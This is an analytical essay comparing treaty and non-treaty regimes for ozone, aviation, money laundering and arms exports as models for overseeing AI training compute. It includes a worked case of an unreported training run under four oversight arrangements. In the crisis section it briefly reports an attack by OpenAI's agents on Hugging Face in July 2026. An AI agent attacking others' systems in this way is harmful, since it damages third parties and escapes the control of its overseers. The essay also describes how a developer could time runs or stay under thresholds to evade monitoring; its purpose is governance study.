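International regimes can put strong or weak pressure on states to join and comply, with or without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation are treaties that create serious disadvantages for countries that stay out or fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no treaty but puts similar pressure on countries. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty, yet a country that stays out loses almost nothing. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that export arms and sensitive technology, has no treaty and puts hardly any pressure on anyone.

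| | Gain from joining | Loss from staying out | Who judges compliance | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in controlled chemicals, money for poorer states | Members' trade bans | A committee of ten parties, then all parties | Help, warnings, loss of trade rights or funds |
| Civil aviation | Recognition of aircraft certificates and pilots' licences | Separate talks with every country | UN auditors, and the United States and EU for themselves | Publication, then refusal of flights |
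| FATF | A say in the rules | No say, but the same reviews | Experts from other countries, then the members | Public listing, and caution from foreign banks |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | A say in the control lists, confidential information | Little, since the lists are public | Nobody | Nothing |

### The ozone layer: trade bans and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam when scientists found that they destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That ozone blocks ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) by the late 1990s. Every UN member has since joined.

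Without a penalty, a country could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and taken over the business that members gave up. The trade clause, UNEP's *Article 4*, removed most of that opportunity. Members had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The clause also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and required members not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help a non-member make the chemicals. If a member has not accepted the controls on a newer chemical, the others treat it as a non-member for that chemical, so members face the same pressure to accept each extension of the treaty.

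The clause also asked members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible; a customs officer can hardly tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

A non-member can keep trading if the members find that it meets the limits and has reported its data. The index that accompanies UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists their decision on this exemption for Colombia. The exemption makes the bans easier to defend, because they fall on countries that keep using the chemicals rather than on those that simply haven't signed.

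China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They argued that industrial countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. In London in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that covers poorer members' "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra cost of making refrigerators with a substitute gas. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2024 to 2026, members set the fund's budget at $965 million. Developing countries with low consumption of the controlled chemicals also got ten more years to meet each limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise offers technical help to states that forgo nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable fund with mandatory contributions.

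Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls on a listed chemical without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other members. The change binds every member about six months later, even those that voted against it. In 1990 the members replaced the plan to halve CFC consumption with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

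WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains that countries report their own production and trade, and that a 1997 amendment also requires them to license imports and exports. A ten-member committee examines suspected breaches. The secretariat, another member, or a country that expects to miss its own target can refer a case. The committee recommends a response, and the full meeting of members decides. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline. The members restricted its CFC exports, foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

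### The CFC-11 surprise

The committee had no sign of the largest known violation until scientists detected it in atmospheric measurements. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous ten years. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

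The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies told it that they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace a little over half of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China. There were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest.

The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Chinese authorities now inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders, although they reported finding much smaller amounts than the air samples implied. The other members asked for more information and better monitoring, but never formally found China in breach. By 2019 measured worldwide emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier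 level. Chinese enforcement probably caused the fall, given the timing, but this is an inference.

Measurements also confirm that atmospheric levels of the main CFCs are declining, and members report having phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. It is less certain how much of this the treaty caused. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts looked like what countries would have done anyway in their own interest. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers were already working on substitutes. Their argument seems fair for rich countries in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain why India gave up a cheap chemical. Scholars often credit the trade bans with bringing in South Korea, an exporter of cars and refrigerators, and the fund with bringing in China and India. The dates are consistent with this, but nobody can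 say how many countries would have joined with only one of the two inducements.

### Civil aviation: audits of governments

Each country controls the air above its territory, so a scheduled airline needs permission from every country it serves. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. A member must recognise another member's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences if that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country outside the convention would have to arrange recognition separately with each destination.

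ICAO's Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. The country may lawfully fall short, but other governments then know and can refuse to accept its certificates.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited all its members. The auditors examine governments because each government certifies and inspects its own airlines. They check whether the country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots, and calculate the share of requirements it meets. ICAO cannot ground an airline itself, but it publishes a "significant safety concern" if the auditors find an immediate danger that the government does not fix in time.

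Countries can press others to comply with international aviation safety standards by restricting their airlines. The United States has run its own assessments of foreign aviation regulators since 1992. Airlines from a country that fails may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any. Since 2006 the EU has kept a list of airlines that may not fly there, and the list sometimes covers every airline from a country.

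An ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified airlines. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights. ICAO published its concern in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

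A government has its own reasons to refuse an unsafe aircraft, which might crash on its territory or kill its citizens. This makes enforcement more dependable than in regimes where a country must give something up to punish another. But enforcement also invites suspicion, because it can benefit the enforcing country's airlines. While Mexico had a failing American safety rating, from 2021 to 2023, American airlines could add flights between the two countries and Mexican airlines could not.

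Refusals work less well against a country with willing partners. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put foreign-owned leased aircraft on its own register while many were still registered abroad. ICAO published a safety concern that June. Russian airlines had already lost most Western routes because of the war, and they kept flying at home and to countries such as Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

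Aviation safety audit scores and lost routes are on record, but the audits' effect on accidents is harder to establish. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously, though the decline began decades before the audits and owes much to better aircraft, navigation and training. Countries with low scores tend to have worse safety records. This does not show that audits prevent crashes, because many of these countries also have less money for airports and equipment.

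### FATF: a list without a treaty

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, and together with regional sister bodies it covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Members help write its 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks identify their customers. Non-members go through the same kind of review and can be placed on the same lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering, without having agreed to any treaty.

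Experts from other countries carry out each FATF review. They compare the country's laws with FATF's recommendations and rate its results on 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report. In June 2026, FATF adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026).

A country with poor enough results usually has at least a year to improve. If it does not, FATF may place it on the "grey list". According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), a listed country has committed to fix its weaknesses within an agreed time. It leaves the list after completing its action plan and passing an on-site visit. The list had 22 names in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18. A separate "blacklist" has three. National Law Review's *FATF Removes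 Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for closer checks on business with Myanmar. FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar too if the country has not made more progress by February 2027.

FATF has no power over any bank, so a listing works through national law and the banks' own caution. American banks that hold accounts for foreign banks must consider how well those banks are supervised in their home countries, and extra checks cost money. A bank may charge customers from a listed country more, delay their payments or drop them. National Law Review notes that grey-listing does not require extra checks on every customer from a country, but a bank with few customers there may find it cheaper to leave.

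*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. A 2016 study of international payment messages by Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. Both estimates are relative to what would have happened without a listing, and a country in political or financial trouble may lose investment for other reasons at the same time. Other studies have found little effect.

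There is also evidence that governments respond to being listed. Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than similar unlisted countries. The effect on crime itself is much harder to see. A 2011 UN report estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

A common complaint is that a small group writes rules for everyone, and that these rules burden poor countries most. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. This is probably both because their controls are weak and because the rules suit countries with larger financial systems and more officials. FATF decided in 2024 to focus on richer countries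 and give the least developed ones more time, and this October it agreed to give the latter more support.

Charities object that governments write laws to satisfy FATF and then use them against critics, and that cautious banks delay aid and the money migrants send home. FATF says its measures should not disrupt either.

Critics also accuse FATF of sparing the powerful. The United States long let people own companies anonymously but was never listed. Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, however, have all been listed despite being members. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put it on neither of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

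### Wassenaar: common lists, separate decisions

Thirty-three countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, after the end of a Cold War body in which Western allies could veto each other's sales to communist countries. The arrangement now has 42 members, which agree on two lists of goods that need an export licence, one for weapons and one for "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) leaves each licensing decision to the country concerned.

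A member helps decide what goes on the lists and learns which sales the others have refused. If it approves a sale of a sensitive item that another member refused within the past three years, it must tell the other members. But it may still make the sale, since the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the arrangement has no rule against undercutting. To join, a country must export relevant goods, have adequate export laws and win the consent of every member.

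States lose little by staying out. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) calls the lists a "public good" that any country may use, and says the secretariat he heads holds regular talks with 45 non-members. Israel follows the lists without being a member. But non-members do not receive the confidential reports and cannot object to a new entry.

Nobody audits or punishes the arrangement's members, and there is no procedure for expelling one. According to an analysis reported in WorldECR (2024), Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave.

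The need for consensus has mostly kept new kinds of items off export control lists. In 2023, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that the export control groups that include Russia had trouble agreeing on new list categories, chairs and even joint statements. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists in 2025.

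The discussions are confidential, so outsiders have to look at what other members control on their own to infer which items Russia blocked. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that adopted national lists of emerging technologies. The lists differ in wording and coverage, so a company could need a licence in one country but not in its neighbour. In 2025 the EU added its own common entries, including quantum computers and very fast chips.

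On 20 November 2026, the EU added further controls on less powerful data-centre chips and on equipment for making chips with extreme-ultraviolet light (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). The member states had committed to these controls outside Wassenaar's consensus process. That does not prove that Russia vetoed each one. The United States had already gone further with its own chip rules, without waiting for Wassenaar.

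Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on some changes to its controls. In 2024, according to the Arrangement, they agreed on new controls for sub-orbital spacecraft and for technology to produce metal powders for 3D printing. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries for lasers and cameras, and the removal of some underwater lights and cameras that no longer had military significance. Russia seems willing to accept technical updates, relaxed rules and some new controls.

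According to the same statement, the arrangement has helped prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, but this can't be tested with published figures. Members keep their reports of refused licences confidential, and a refusal doesn't show whether the buyer found another seller. The clearest effect is on national law, because many governments copy the lists into binding rules. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the EU updated its own list six times between September 2021 and December 2025 to keep up with Wassenaar and similar groups and, more recently, with controls that Wassenaar members had agreed on without Russia.

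## Do these precedents fit computing power, and how do the options compare?

People who want an international overseer for AI most often name the IAEA as the template. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and several scholars have done so, according to Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). The nuclear comparison works fairly well for chips but badly for the models trained on them. Other regimes fit parts of the problem better.

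### Chips as a controlled material

Chips, like uranium, are physical goods that an inspector can count, and few firms can make the best ones. Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that the chip supply is easier to monitor than the uranium supply, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers, perhaps soon ten. Belfield's comparison is fairer because it counts suppliers on both sides, rather than comparing chip suppliers with countries that have nuclear weapons, and it supports the same conclusion.

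Frontier data centres are also big and expensive. Brundage thinks an agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, each of which involves billions of dollars, but he expects the top 100 to be much harder. The world has enough chips for hundreds of clusters like the one in the example, so an agency that watched only the top ten sites could easily miss a 90-day run that reached a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

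Krawec tested the comparison in more detail. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She then judged how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She discusses three at length:

| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
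| Database of open sources | Public collection of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond a country's duties | Developers publish compute totals, incidents and audits | Medium | It depends on the companies' willingness |
| Itemised list of the nuclear material in a plant | Confidential list of the chips, memory, network and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low | It needs an authority that can demand the list |

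Krawec gives the lowest grade to hardware lists, the tool that matters most for overseeing compute. She picked the three to illustrate different levels of promise, so they don't show how many of the 24 would work. Her grade for hardware lists seems too strict, because it assumes that only a central international body could demand them. Malaysia is preparing to make data centres declare some of their chips, and the United States requires monthly reports on certain shipments to five countries. But no one can compare such lists across borders.

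The open-source database could be set up first. Krawec reports that each IAEA analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day updating the agency's version. An overseer could use the new database to decide which declarations to question, though not to prove a violation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a country's holding 25 kilograms of it is grounds for suspicion, whereas a country with 32,500 AI chips may just have a cloud company. An overseer therefore has to find out what the chips were used for, and even a very large training run is a small part of that use. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. If these shares are applied to the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026, the run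 in the example would, for 90 days, take up 0.3% of American capacity, 1.4% of Chinese capacity or 4.3% of European capacity. To rule out such a run in China from accounts alone, an overseer would have to explain nearly 99% of what the country's chips did in those three months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match on this point, since it covers thousands of private factories that use dangerous substances for ordinary purposes. But a typical plant can go over a decade without an inspection, and AI chips go out of date long before that.

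Ownership is more complicated for chips than for nuclear plants. An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer, so each of the three governments could say the others are responsible. Aviation partly solves this problem by requiring every aircraft on an international flight to have a country of registration, which is responsible for its safety. A chip registry could assign a responsible state in the same way. But a government can also use a register to keep property under its control, as Russia did when it re-registered leased aircraft in 2022.

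The amount that matters changes much faster for compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed the same for decades, but if efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of eight in under two years.

The biggest difference from these precedents is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors who find hidden plutonium can put it back under seal, but if they find a hidden model, they can't know how many copies exist. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that Chinese models with published parameters already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Control over chips can limit how many people run such a model at once, but it can't recall copies that have already been released.

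Compute is also only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally have states approve a developer's argument that its model is safe, but they use a threshold for pre-training compute because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a study of legal rules that rely on such stand-ins, describes how one failed in arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so it did not break the treaty. The two countries did not agree on a ban that covered such missiles until 1979. A developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ FLOP and improve the model with a method that the rule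 doesn't count.

Loopholes like this matter more if governments are slow to close them. According to The Indian Express, a UN group of experts on cyberspace first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The permanent UN mechanism that now continues this work is still non-binding.

### Findings without enforcement

Brundage wants an IAEA for AI, but he wrote about the limits of that model in 2025, during the bombing of Iran. He noted that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. He also describes a "last mile" that inspectors find hard to cover. They can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but it is harder to tell whether its leaders have decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. Similarly, an AI inspector might count every chip in a building and still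 not know that the company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down automated research.

An overseer also needs time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that diplomats could act if Iran broke the deal. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or less, while others might take months, but says nobody knows yet. The length of an ordinary training run depends on the number of chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on 32,500 H100s but only nine days on 325,000, so the largest sites would need permanent sensors. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could do some of the monitoring, but nobody has shown that rivals would accept their findings.

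His argument has become stronger since 2025, because the strikes also ended the inspections that had supplied the facts.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements for lessons about AI. Drawing on that work, Wasil argues that inspectors can establish facts but the major powers decide what happens next. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation by November, when Wasil was writing. He adds that the IAEA's founders could point to the bombs dropped on Japan, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat.

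Wasil doesn't think this makes an agreement pointless. He expects compliance to come and go, and would be content if an agreement gave researchers time to learn how to control very capable systems. He thinks it could give them 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on relations between the great powers. This goal is more modest than permanent control but still ambitious, since New START lasted 15 years and its inspections only nine.

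### One unreported run under four arrangements

Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 32,500 H100s in a country that has no law on training compute. A Chinese developer rents all the chips through a company registered in the host country and says it will use them to answer customers' questions. It then trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days without reporting the run to anyone.

**A supplier state's export rules.** The developer has about 43 times the 758 H100s that the American rule of November 2026 allows without a licence, but the records show a local customer. BIS would learn who was behind that customer only through the owner's checks, an informant or an intelligence agency. Its officers could visit the site only with the host government's consent. BIS would judge the case alone. Because the owner is American, BIS could press the company hard to cut off the customer within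 days, and later impose fines. If a French developer had carried out the same run, BIS would have had no reason to look into it.

**An international inspectorate.** If the host country has joined, inspectors know from the chip registry that the site could carry out such a run, and they have the right to enter. If they visited every six months, a 90-day run that started at a random time would have about a 50% chance of overlapping with a visit. But a developer who knew the schedule could start the day after a visit and finish three months before the next. Power sensors could detect the run earlier, if they work on a cluster this large. The agency's board would decide whether the host had failed in its duties. If it had, exporters would refuse the country large chip sales under Belfield's scheme, even though the owner and the developer are both foreign.

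Exporters might also hesitate to punish their own customers. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) point out in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that sanctions last only if the states that have to impose them have a reason to do so. Unlike refusing to admit unsafe aircraft, refusing to sell chips costs the exporter income and mostly benefits others.

**Mutual checks between two rivals.** The United States and China have agreed to let each other's inspectors into data centres on their own soil, but this one is in neither country. Washington can ask the American owner about its customer. If an American developer had rented the same building, Beijing would have to rely on satellites and spies. Satellite images could reveal a site this large but would not show whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. Each government decides for itself whether the other has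 cheated, and Beijing could say that a private company acted without its knowledge. Washington might then complain, delay its next concession or resume its own large training runs. It could also threaten sabotage, but the target would be in a third country.

**A treaty without an inspectorate.** The host has promised to prevent unreported runs on its territory, much as members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to prevent the making of such weapons. An employee, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service might reveal the run. Otherwise the world would learn of it only when the developer released the model, if at all. Only the host's officials could enter the building and decide whether anyone had broken the law. Other members could call a meeting or complain to the Security Council, where China has a veto. The case would probably embarrass the host and give it a reason to pass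 a law.

Timing limits all four responses. If someone stops the run on day 60, the developer already has a model trained with 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and can easily copy it out of the country. The developer could then do the remaining third of the training elsewhere in about 97 days on 10,000 H100s, at a site close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Koremenos and colleagues compare international institutions by five features: who belongs, which issues they cover, how far they centralise tasks, who controls them, and how they adapt to change. The table compares the four arrangements on these features, as well as on speed and the protection of secrets. One state's export rules are not an institution under Koremenos and colleagues' definition, because the state did not negotiate them with other countries, but they can be compared on the same features.

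| | Supplier's export rules | International inspectorate | Mutual checks | Treaty without an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | One state, with effects on many that have no say | States that join | Two rivals, plus any host that consents | Any state that signs |
| Scope | Chips and customers | Declared chips and runs, suspected sites | Large sites in the two countries | Whatever members promise |
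| Centralisation | One government does everything | One body holds the registry and sends inspectors | None | A small secretariat at most |
| Control | The supplier's government | A board of member states | Each rival judges for itself | Each host on its own territory |
| Flexibility | Can change within days, for better or worse | Staff could adjust thresholds within agreed limits | Short agreements that both sides renew | Amendments need new negotiations |
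| Speed in the invented case | Days, once someone notices | Weeks or months | Days to complain, with no fixed end | Possibly no response |
| Protection of secrets | BIS learns about customers, not models | Depends on seals, sensors and trusted staff | A rival's inspectors come on site | Little is exposed, and little is checked |

The supplier state can act fastest but would learn little about training from its rules. The inspectorate would know most, but it could act only after its members agreed. Koremenos and colleagues also stress that states that all want an agreement may still disagree about which one, a difficulty that no design removes. Limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP might both be better than none, but they would restrain different companies.

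### One body or several

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a regime complex will govern AI, rather than a single organisation. A regime complex is a set of overlapping arrangements that have different members and tasks and no authority over one another. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds and development banks.

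The paper argues that such a mixture suits AI because separate bodies can work on science, access and security at the same time. Each can also choose its members, so a small group can act when the whole UN would be deadlocked, and governments can begin with non-binding promises while a treaty isn't feasible. But without coordination, the bodies may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. A dissatisfied country can also turn to another forum or set up a rival one.

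In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single central body with many separate ones. A central body would have more political weight, and countries with few diplomats could follow one set of negotiations more easily than ten. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and it would have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak ones that many do. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many.

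Switching forums can strengthen a rule. Koremenos and colleagues recall that the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the UN's intellectual property agency to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement. But the same freedom to choose forums would let a country that disliked inspections support only forums that don't conduct them.

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by four reasons for acting internationally: effects that cross borders, companies that move to the laxest country, governments with unequal expertise, and rules that have to fit together. It finds strong benefits from international action in overseeing compute providers, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits in controlling chip distribution. The invented case fits this result. Rules for data centres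 work well only if many hosts adopt them, because a developer can look for a host without a compute rule. A few supplier states can control chip sales without waiting for the rest.

A combination might have stopped the invented run sooner than any of the four arrangements alone. A host law could require the owner to report any customer with more than 10,000 chips. A sensor tested by engineers from several countries could show whether those chips were training a model, and the owner's government could then order the company to cut the customer off. The bodies responsible for these three steps would not need each other's powers, but they would need to agree on one definition of a training run and promise to pass reports on within days. Differing thresholds or separate legal reviews would soon use up the 90 days.

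Governments have taken small steps toward linking existing AI initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that talks at the UN in Geneva in July 2026 led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect them and develop common safety baselines. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister wants coalitions of like-minded countries, and that Britain is considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents. These efforts could produce shared definitions, but they give nobody the right to enter a data centre.

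### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that better-designed institutions will persuade the great powers. They write that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining its models and training. They therefore think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction too damaging.

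Their three case studies show that a crisis is not enough by itself. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond. It led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international Financial Stability Board. In 2017 the WannaCry computer attack infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and ignored a weak World Health Organization.

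Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 met only some of these conditions. The cause became fairly clear, and security experts could explain it. But the known harm fell mainly on one company, and no international body had a mandate to respond. Inquiries, an appeal at the UN and a voluntary accord followed, but no limit on training, which is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues' theory would predict.

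Three cases are too few to establish such a theory, especially since Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their variety. Some regimes also began without a disaster. Governments planned the aviation system in 1944 because they expected air travel to grow, and they signed the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had done most of its harm. In both cases, though, countries had more to gain from agreeing than the US government now sees in a limit on training.

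Crises can make governments move fast. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff, points to the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries with a shared problem set up soon after the 1973 oil shock. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted conventions on warning and helping each other in a nuclear accident within five months. A convention on the safety of the plants themselves took until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports, without inspectors. An AI accident might likewise lead quickly to a better hotline and only much later to a limit on training compute.

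Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare agreements in advance. Their example is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries agreed to add it to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. Such an agreement would need a settled core, parts that negotiators could adapt to a particular crisis, and existing organisations that could carry it out. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could supply some of the text, but no organisation exists to carry it out.

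The tools for checking an agreement also take time to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. If a crisis came before anyone had tested power sensors on a large cluster, governments might sign a limit within months and have no reliable way to check it except switching off the chips.
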